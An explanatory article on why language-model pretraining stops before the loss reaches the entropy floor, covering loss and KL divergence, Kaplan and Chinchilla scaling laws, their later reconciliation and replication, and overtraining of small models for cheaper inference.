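# Why language-model pretraining stops before the loss converges, and what that means for arguments about perfect predictors

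## What would it mean for pretraining to converge?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, given the text so far. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network's output depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the network stretches of text from a very large corpus, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the result is a base model.

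A base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent through later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces the attempts that score well. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure of error developers track during pretraining does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Whether pretraining has converged is therefore a question about the base model.

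In one pass, or epoch, a model trains on the whole dataset once. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

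Developers usually stop pretraining while the model's predictions are still improving. Determining how much further they could improve requires a measure of error and its lowest possible value.

### Loss and the entropy floor

Convergence is measured by the loss, which is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. In Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", the model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1. Averaging over every token in a body of text gives the overall loss in nats per token. This is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the loss.

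*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. A good code uses fewer bits for more probable tokens, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file.

The loss generally can't fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. A simple example is a source that emits only the letters A and B, where the probability of each letter depends only on the letter before it. After an A, the next letter is B with probability 0.2. After a B, the next letter is A with probability 0.3. In the long run, 60% of the letters are A and 40% are B, because at those shares switches from A to B are as frequent as switches from B to A (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3).

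Suppose a model has these probabilities exactly right. After an A, its average loss is −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.5004 nats. After a B, it is −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 = 0.6109 nats. Weighting by how often each letter occurs gives 0.6 × 0.5004 + 0.4 × 0.6109 = 0.5446 nats per letter. No predictor can have a lower average loss, so this is the entropy floor of the source. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds that floor. Four predictors compare as follows.

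| Predictor | Loss (nats per letter) | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds for A and B, always | 0.6931 | 0.1486 |
| 60% A and 40% B, whatever came before | 0.6730 | 0.1284 |
| A 24% chance of switching, whichever letter came before | 0.5511 | 0.0065 |
| The true probabilities | 0.5446 | 0 |

The third predictor's loss is slightly above the floor. It has learned that letters tend to repeat, but it treats A and B alike, so it overestimates the chance of leaving A and underestimates the chance of leaving B. A thousand letters would compress to about 795 bits with this predictor and about 786 with the true probabilities.

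### Why zero excess loss means the true probabilities

The toy source illustrates an identity that holds for any text distribution. Fix some preceding text. Write p(w) for the true probability that the next token is w, and q(w) for the model's probability. Token w turns up with frequency p(w) and costs −ln q(w), so

expected loss = −Σ p(w) ln q(w) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) + Σ p(w) ln( p(w) / q(w) )

The first sum on the right is the entropy. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from the true distribution p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. For the 24% predictor it is 0.0046 after an A and 0.0094 after a B, and their weighted average is the 0.0065 in the table.

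Lowering the expected loss is therefore the same task as lowering the divergence, as *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) explains for both whole texts and single tokens. If no other model could have an expected loss lower than a given model's by more than some small amount δ, then none could have a divergence lower by more than δ either.

A perfect predictor is a hypothetical model whose excess loss is zero, so by the identity its probabilities are the true ones. It still cannot always predict what comes next, and on the toy source its best single guess is wrong 24% of the time. The identity covers only text that the distribution can produce, because the model's predictions after a passage with probability zero do not affect the loss.

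A model with a very small excess loss can still make large errors in rare situations, because the loss is an average that weights each situation by how often it occurs. If the model is off by 2 nats in a situation that arises once in a million tokens, that error adds only 0.000002 nats to the excess loss.

The loss floor for the toy source can be calculated from a formula, but nobody has such a formula for human text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a well-known test sentence, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A person asked who feared violence would be certain of the answer, so the entropy is zero. A model split evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it excess. At another point in a text, the same 0.69 nats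 might be pure entropy, because a human writer could equally have gone either way. The corpus alone can't distinguish the two cases, because it records which word the writer chose but not how likely the alternatives were.

Researchers therefore estimate the floor indirectly, mostly by fitting formulas known as scaling laws to the losses of many models and extrapolating. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) called the constant term in such a fit the "irreducible loss" and the shrinking term the "reducible loss". They interpreted the constant as the entropy, on the stated assumption that with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute, the network could match the data distribution exactly. On photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, their billion-parameter models came within a few nats per image of the estimated floor. They could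 not get a meaningful estimate for natural language.

The "true distribution" of human text is also somewhat artificial. Arora and Goyal treat a corpus as a sample from an underlying distribution of what people write, which is a modelling choice. The resulting loss floor is specific to one mixture of text and one tokenization, so changing the mixture changes both the floor and the perfect predictor.

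### Training loss and test loss

Everything above concerns the expected loss on text from the distribution. A training program measures the loss on the text it is processing, and whether the two agree depends on whether the model has already trained on that text.

On a single pass, the model meets each stretch of text before any of its parameters have adjusted to it. The loss at that moment is a fair sample of the loss on unseen text. Developers also keep some text out of training and measure the loss on that, the test loss; when the model has seen its corpus only once or a few times, Arora and Goyal note, the two numbers end up almost the same. (This assumes that the corpus does not contain many copies of the same documents.)

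On a second pass, the parameters have already moved to make these particular sentences more probable, so the training loss now mixes prediction with recall. If a network is large enough to store a thousand-letter sequence from the toy source, its training loss on that sequence can approach zero after enough passes, well below the floor of 0.5446. This doesn't violate the floor, which limits only the average loss on new text. The stored letters don't help the network predict a new sequence, and they raise its loss if it still predicts them confidently.

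*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compared training on reused and fresh data in image classifiers. One copy of a network trained on 50,000 images for 100 passes and another on 5 million images for a single pass, so both took the same number of steps. Training on fresh images lowers the expected error on the whole distribution, whereas training on reused images directly lowers only the error on those 50,000. The copy that reused images developed a large gap between training and test error, but its test error stayed close to that of the other copy. Across 500 randomly drawn network designs, the two test errors were often within 3% of each other. Once the first copy classified almost all of its reused images correctly, it had little left to learn from them, while more fresh images would have kept improving the second. The experiment is not direct evidence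 about language models, but it shows that repeating data can make training loss an unreliable measure of test performance well before it makes the model much worse than one trained on fresh data.

So only the loss on unseen text can be compared with the entropy floor, and "loss" below means that one.

### Three things that people call convergence

In the strictest sense, convergence means that the loss reaches the entropy floor. This happens with toy sources. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the network type behind modern language models, on the A-and-B source above with the same values of 0.2 and 0.3. Its test loss settled at the floor, and its predicted probabilities matched the true ones.

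A weaker sense of convergence is reaching the lowest loss that a given architecture and dataset allow. For example, if the 24% predictor's architecture has room for only one number, the chance of switching, then the best value for that number is 0.24, and the excess loss stays at 0.0065 however long training continues. A limited dataset has a similar effect. If the training text contains fifty As and thirteen of them are followed by a B, the best-supported estimate is 0.26, and further passes over the same text will not change it to 0.2.

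For real language, context length is one such limit. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate floor for each context length n, equal to the entropy of the next token given only the previous n tokens. A model with a context of n tokens cannot go below this floor, even with infinite data and ample capacity. The floor falls as n grows because earlier text carries information about the next token. The paper's measured rates of decline imply that doubling a short context removes about a fifth of the remaining distance to the long-context floor in a collection of simple stories, and about a sixth in Wikipedia articles.

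Cagnetta and colleagues also work out how the size of the dataset limits what a model can learn. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and estimates of such links from a dataset of P tokens have a random error of about 1/√P. Links weaker than that can't be distinguished from noise, so the amount of data determines a distance beyond which the model cannot use earlier text, even if that text fits in the context.

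Machine-learning theory has names for these shortfalls. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of error: approximation error, which comes from choosing from a restricted class of predictors; estimation error, which comes from fitting a sample instead of the whole distribution; and optimisation error, which comes from stopping at an approximate solution. A model at the limit of its set-up has no optimisation error, but reaching the entropy floor requires eliminating the other two as well.

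The loosest sense of convergence is a learning curve that looks flat, which guarantees neither of the other two senses. Makkuva and colleagues found that transformers with two or more layers first levelled off at the loss of a predictor that ignores context, then fell to the lowest achievable loss after more training. For the A-and-B source, those losses are 0.6730 and 0.5446. If training had stopped at the plateau, the models would have learned nothing about the order of the symbols.

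*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) reports the same pattern in a harder task, where every training sequence came from a different random source and the network had to work out from the sequence itself how likely each symbol was to follow another. The loss stayed nearly flat for a long stretch while the networks predicted from counts of single symbols. Then they changed quickly to using counts of pairs, which brought the loss close to the best possible. The easy partial solution seems to have held them back, since they learned faster when the training sources made single-symbol counts useless.

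A loss curve can also flatten permanently above the lowest loss the network could reach. With switching probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the one-layer network of Makkuva and colleagues often got stuck at about 0.666 nats, the loss of a predictor that ignores context. They proved that some setting of the same parameters reaches the lowest possible loss, about 0.619 nats. The network stopped getting stuck when they gave it separate parameters for reading symbols and for predicting them, instead of one shared set.

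These are tiny networks trained on artificial sources, but there is some sign that the mechanism is not confined to them. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied similar plateaus in small transformers. They found two symptoms of these plateaus, repetitive output and internal representations that are nearly parallel to one another, early in the pretraining of the openly released Pythia and OLMo language models. However, a large model's loss averages over a huge number of patterns, so a plateau in one of them may not be visible in the loss curve.

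Training a model to the limit of its set-up also doesn't always bring the loss closer to the floor. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) notes that when computing time is fixed, a more exact optimisation may require fewer examples or a simpler class of predictors, and either can raise the total error. A developer who wants the lowest loss for the money may therefore do better to leave the optimisation unfinished.

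Actual pretraining runs stop before the loss reaches the entropy floor. Some arguments about AI assume a model that has reached it, so their conclusions may not all hold for the models these runs produce.

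## How is a fixed compute budget divided between model size and data?

A developer usually knows the compute budget first, because it depends on how many chips are available and for how long. Training compute, measured in floating-point operations, is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so for a given budget a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as many tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget. Two influential studies, from 2020 and 2022, found different optimal splits, but in both, training stops well before the loss converges.

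### Large models, stopped early

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along smooth power laws. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5% when neither data nor compute was the bottleneck. Larger models also needed less text than smaller ones to reach any given loss.

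These results imply that training to convergence is a poor use of compute. As a model nears the lowest loss its size allows, each further token helps it less, and eventually the same compute would lower the loss more in a larger model. The equations Kaplan and colleagues fitted put the best stopping point about 10% above the loss the model would reach with unlimited training. That loss is the limit for a given architecture (convergence in the weaker sense), not the entropy floor. Compared with training to within 2% of the converged loss, which they took to be normal practice, the efficient run reached the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer parameter updates and 65% less compute.

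"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that the compute-optimal number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the optimal model therefore had about 5.4 times the parameters and trained on only 1.9 times the tokens. Developers followed this advice over the next two years, training GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, each on roughly 300 billion tokens.

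Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their trends could not continue forever, because data grew so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what the data could support. The predicted loss would reach that limit at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the entropy of the text, and warned that these numbers were highly uncertain.

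### Equal growth of parameters and tokens

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways.

In the first method, the researchers trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they chose nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to the losses for each budget, with its lowest point marking the best model size. This is called the IsoFLOP method, after FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation. In the third, they fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs together.

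| Estimate | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss across training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| IsoFLOP parabolas | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted loss formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

By these estimates, a model with ten times the compute should have roughly three times the parameters and train on three times the tokens. The large models of the time were much too big for their compute budgets. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter, and the three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for the same compute.

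Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of English text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

The two models also differed in how they were trained. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments) and stored its parameters at higher precision during training. An appendix to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* shows that those two changes alone improved a 680-million-parameter model. The appendix also includes a better controlled comparison of model sizes, at the much smaller budget of 10²¹ operations. One model had 4.74 billion parameters, close to what Kaplan and colleagues recommended,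 and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the paper's own recommendation. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment. Training programs usually lower it during a run, and the final loss is lowest when the decline ends at about the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and had used intermediate losses from these runs as estimates for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those intermediate points, so the losses were higher than a short run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length.

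Two later studies found other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) looked at how each group counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers the network can process. These are a negligible part of a large model but half of a model with about 20 million total parameters, and many of the 2020 models were smaller than that. Pearce and Song used the 2022 loss formula to generate artificial training curves for models in the 2020 size range, and left the embeddings out of the count. The fitted exponent for parameters was 0.74 with one set of coefficients and 0.78 with another. With all parameters counted, the same formulas give 0.46 and 0.51.

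Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used over 900 real training runs and corrected one thing at a time. They began by reproducing the 2020 set-up, which gave an exponent of 0.84 on a dataset of web pages. (The corresponding figure in the 2020 study is 0.88; the better-known 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text processed per update.)

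Counting the computation in the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. The warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, had lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For small models, that was at least as long as the best training run. Shortening the warmup for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate decline to the length of each run, the remedy Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, lowered it only slightly more, to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size gave 0.50, in runs that kept the learning rate constant after warmup.

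Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted at small scale, but in the experiments of Porian and colleagues, correcting the count closed a little over a third of it. Both studies support equal scaling, and both are evidence against the learning-rate explanation. Lowering the learning rate during training reduces the loss substantially but has little effect on which model size is best.

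### The loss formula and its minimum

The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues is the most useful for asking how far training is from convergence, because it predicts the loss for any combination of size and data, including inefficient ones. The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five quantities are constants fitted to the observed losses.

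E is the entropy floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss that remains however long the model trains, because it has only N parameters. The previous section called this the approximation error. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. It combines estimation error and optimisation error, because in a single pass the model cannot take more steps without seeing more text. Further training on new text would remove this part of the loss.

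To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N), which follows from C = 6ND:

L(N) = E + A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b

A larger N reduces the size term and increases the data term. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−aA/N^(a+1) + bB(6/C)^b N^(b−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives the condition for the optimum:

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

The left side measures how fast the loss falls per proportional increase in parameters, and the right side does the same for tokens. A 1% increase in either costs the same compute, so if one side were larger, shifting some compute towards it would lower the loss. Solving for N and D gives

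N = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) · (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (bB/aA)^(1/(a+b)) · (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

When the exponents a and b are equal, the best model size and number of training tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so the best number of tokens per parameter stays the same.

Putting the best N back into the size term shows that it shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). The data term is always a/b times as large as the size term, so it shrinks at the same rate, and so does their sum:

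excess loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

Both terms are therefore positive at any finite budget. The size term always makes up b/(a+b) of the excess loss, and the data term makes up a/(a+b). Because a and b are nearly equal, about half of a compute-optimal model's excess loss comes from stopping early. A larger budget brings the loss closer to the floor but doesn't change that share.

### What the replication found

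In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues repeated the third method for the research group Epoch AI. They recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 of the original runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. Their main fit leaves out five runs with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
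|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Replication | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |
| Replication with the five runs kept | 1.89 | 463.3 | 0.345 | 12530 | 0.452 |

One of the two faults in the original fit was rounding. The 2022 paper printed b as 0.28, and the more precise value, 0.2849, appeared only in comments in its source file. Because b is the exponent of a number in the hundreds of billions, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

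The other fault was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. The errors then looked so small that the program stopped before it had found the best coefficients. The original team confirmed this. (Their curve fit, unlike their language models, really should have run to convergence.)

The early stop also explains two oddities in the 2022 results. The reported range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The fitted formula also implied that Chinchilla should have had about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained on about 20. The replication's formula gives about 20 as well. The equal-scaling recipe still held, but Besiroglu and colleagues list other work that had already used the faulty coefficients,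 including studies of inference costs and carbon footprints and some of Epoch AI's own earlier work.

### Chinchilla in numbers

With the replication's main coefficients, the formula gives these values for Chinchilla:

- size term: 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 0.0815 nats
- data term: 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.0752 nats

Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.1567 nats, and adding E gives a total loss of 1.974. The model was very close to the fitted optimum, which for its budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter.

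If Chinchilla had trained on new text forever, the data term would have disappeared and the loss would have fallen from 1.974 to 1.899. Chinchilla therefore stopped about 4% above its converged loss, compared with the 10% that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. The converged loss is still 0.0815 nats above the irreducible loss, which is more than half of the original excess, so more data alone could not have halved the excess.

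The next table spends Chinchilla's budget in other ways. (Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.214 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| 700 billion | 140 billion | 0.037 | 0.175 | 0.211 |

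The third row has Gopher's size and slightly more data than Gopher received. Its model is four times too large, which adds only 0.018 nats of excess loss. But even small reductions in loss take a lot of compute at this point, so a well-divided run could reach the same loss with about 53% of the compute. Smaller errors in model size waste much less. Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their own equations that any model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute.

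The exponent ab/(a+b), which is 0.178 with these coefficients, determines how much compute it takes to get closer to the floor. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla, that would mean training a model with about 510 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens, which would lower the loss from 1.974 to 1.896. This would take about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat less than Meta used for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Halving the excess loss again would take another factor of 49, and reducing it to a tenth of Chinchilla's would take about 400,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

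### How the recipe stands in 2025 and 2026

The figure of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up well in reanalyses of the original data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) counts the original models' parameters in three ways, and the ratio stays near 20 each time. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D. The network fits the 245 recovered runs better than the formula does but implies almost the same split, with parameters growing as C^0.48 and tokens as C^0.50.

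Extrapolating to the budgets of current models is less reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10²⁶ operations their fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The best ratio of data to parameters also depends on the training data. DeepSeek's researchers found in 2024 that the higher the quality of the data, the more of the budget should go into parameters. The type of text seems to matter less. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their IsoFLOP analysis on computer code, the optimal number of parameters grew as C^0.53, close to the result for general text.

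The best split also depends on the architecture. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a network whose compute grows linearly with context length. In a transformer, the compute used to relate tokens to one another grows with the square of that length. Across 672 training runs, the best xLSTM for a given compute budget was larger than the best transformer. The best transformer also became smaller as the context grew, because relating tokens to one another took a rising share of its compute. The approximation C = 6ND omits that share, so it becomes less accurate for long contexts.

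Mixture-of-experts models complicate the ratio further because they use only a few of their many alternative blocks of parameters for each token. Their training compute depends on the parameters in use, but their capacity also depends on the rest, so "tokens per parameter" can mean two quite different numbers. The two exponents can also be unequal. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a mixture-of-experts model for text and images in which one exponent is nearly twice the other. In that case, the best number of tokens per parameter changes by about a factor of two for every tenfold increase in compute, so a fixed rule such as 20 to 1 soon fails.

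Czech and colleagues mainly criticize the IsoFLOP method, which many developers use because it is simple. The method fits a parabola to the curve of loss against model size, but the curve is not a true parabola. Unless a and b are equal, it is also lopsided, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is slightly off the true minimum. The error grows when the trial models cover a wide range of sizes or are not centred on the best one. Using data from Meta's report on Llama 3, they estimate that the method gave a token count about 60% too high for the largest model. Because the loss changes slowly near the optimum, this would waste only about 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million. Fitting the full formula directly avoids most of the problem.

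The formula simply adds the size and data terms, whereas the 2020 formula also applied an exponent to their sum. *Skaling* (2026) restores that exponent. On one large set of training runs, this cut the prediction error to about a third of its previous value for larger models and to less than half for larger datasets. It helped only slightly for predictions far outside the fitted range in both model size and data. Beck and colleagues also found that an extra exponent improved the fit.

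Czech and colleagues report that the largest models in leading families are still often trained close to the compute-optimal point. Developers usually train small and medium-sized models on much more data than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### The floor is an extrapolation

The distances from the floor given above all depend on E, which is estimated by fitting the formula rather than measured directly. E is the loss the formula predicts for a model with infinitely many parameters trained on infinite data. The losses in the chart used for the replication run from 5 down to about 2, so all three estimates of E are lower than any loss reached by the models used in the fit.

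Small changes to the fit can shift E enough to substantially change the estimated excess loss. The replication's standard error for E is 0.03 nats, about a fifth of its estimate of Chinchilla's excess loss. Keeping the five unusual runs in the fit raises E by 0.07 nats. With the original coefficients, Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.227 nats, and halving it takes 88 times the compute. With the five runs kept, the excess loss is 0.125 nats, and halving it takes 35 times the compute. The three fits predict total losses for Chinchilla within 0.1 nats of one another, but the largest estimate of its excess loss is almost twice the smallest.

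E also includes any loss that doesn't depend on N or D, such as the loss caused by the original models' limited context of 2,048 tokens. The close match between Kaplan and colleagues' guess of 1.7 nats and the original estimate of 1.69 is probably a coincidence, because the two studies used different datasets and vocabularies.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how loosely the data can constrain such formulas. They applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data and Meta's for Llama 3, then searched for other coefficients that matched the same runs at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by factors of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Better fitting would remove some of this spread,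 because the standard procedure does not find the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

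## Why are small models trained far past the compute-optimal point?

The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer trains a model once, whereas inference (running the finished model) takes about 2N operations for every token the model reads or writes, for as long as anyone uses it. A smaller model needs fewer operations per token, so developers often choose one and train it well past the compute-optimal point. Researchers call this overtraining. It differs from overfitting, in which a model gets better at its own training text and worse at new text.

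Inference used a lot of energy even before chatbots became popular. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites Google's figure that inference made up 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, and a figure of 65% for a language model at Meta in 2022.

### The cheapest way to reach a given loss

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute over the model's lifetime:

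minimise 6ND + 2N·D_inf, subject to E + A/N^a + B/D^b = target loss

Here D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process in use, counting both the users' text and its own. There is no general formula for the best N and D, so Sardana and colleagues found them numerically. However, the condition that they must satisfy is simple. A 1% increase in parameters adds 1% to the cost of both training and inference, while a 1% increase in training tokens adds only to the cost of training. At the optimum, each must reduce the loss in proportion to what it costs:

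a·A/N^a = (1 + D_inf/(3D)) · b·B/D^b

Without inference, the bracket equals 1 and the condition reduces to the compute-optimal one. If the model will process three times as many tokens as it trained on, the bracket equals 2. Increasing the parameters by a given percentage then adds twice as much compute as increasing the training data by the same percentage, so at the optimum it must also reduce the loss twice as much. The best model therefore has a larger size term and a smaller data term, which means fewer parameters and more training text.

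The next table applies this condition to a target loss of 2.022 nats, using the corrected coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues. A compute-optimal model needs 33.8 billion parameters to reach that loss. The last column compares each model's lifetime compute with that of the 33.8-billion-parameter model under the same use.

| Tokens processed in use | Best number of parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute saved |
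|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 billion | 0.64 trillion | 19 | – |
| 1 trillion | 23.2 billion | 0.99 trillion | 43 | 7% |
| 10 trillion | 13.4 billion | 2.6 trillion | 193 | 41% |
| 100 trillion | 8.7 billion | 9.9 trillion | 1,140 | 67% |
| 190 trillion | 8.0 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 71% |

The table's lower rows are long extrapolations. Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted to models trained on up to about 100 tokens per parameter overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios. The best ratio for a heavily used model is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

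The main example in "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" is a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text gives the same quality and uses 17% less compute over training and use combined. To match a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which uses 28% less compute. The best size changes less when the model will be used lightly, and a 7-billion-parameter model that will process only 100 billion tokens is best replaced by one with 6 billion parameters.

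These results use the faulty 2022 coefficients, which understate how fast the data term shrinks. Correcting them strengthens the case for overtraining. In the 13-billion-parameter example, the best substitute then has 6.1 billion parameters and trains on about 740 billion tokens, and the saving rises from 17% to 29%.

The calculation assumes that the developer can predict demand before training starts, and that demand depends on the model's loss and not on its size. Sardana and colleagues point out, however, that a smaller model may attract more use because it responds faster.

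### An 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens

The last row of the table uses the model size and amount of training data of Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024. Its training takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about 22% more than Chinchilla's. The formula was fitted to DeepMind's text and models, so it does not predict the loss Meta measured, but it shows how the two choices of model size and data differ.

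| | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Chinchilla: 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | Compute-optimal at 7.2 × 10²³: 81 billion, 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size term | 0.173 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Data term | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| Excess loss | 0.205 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Total loss | 2.022 | 1.974 | 1.968 |

Training on unlimited new text would lower the 8-billion-parameter model's loss by only 0.032 nats, to 1.990. Its training therefore stopped about 1.6% above its converged loss, compared with about 4% for Chinchilla. Of the two, only the smaller model meets the older standard of training to within 2% of convergence.

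Yet the small model is further than Chinchilla from a perfect predictor. Its size term, which more text cannot reduce, is larger than Chinchilla's whole excess loss. Even its converged loss of 1.990 is therefore higher than the 1.974 that Chinchilla had reached when its training stopped, before convergence. By this formula, a model needs more than 10.7 billion parameters to match Chinchilla with a finite amount of text.

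The small model has a higher excess loss than Chinchilla whichever fit is right. With the original 2022 coefficients, the excess loss is 0.250 nats for the small model and 0.227 for Chinchilla. With the replication that keeps five unusual runs, the values are 0.191 and 0.125.

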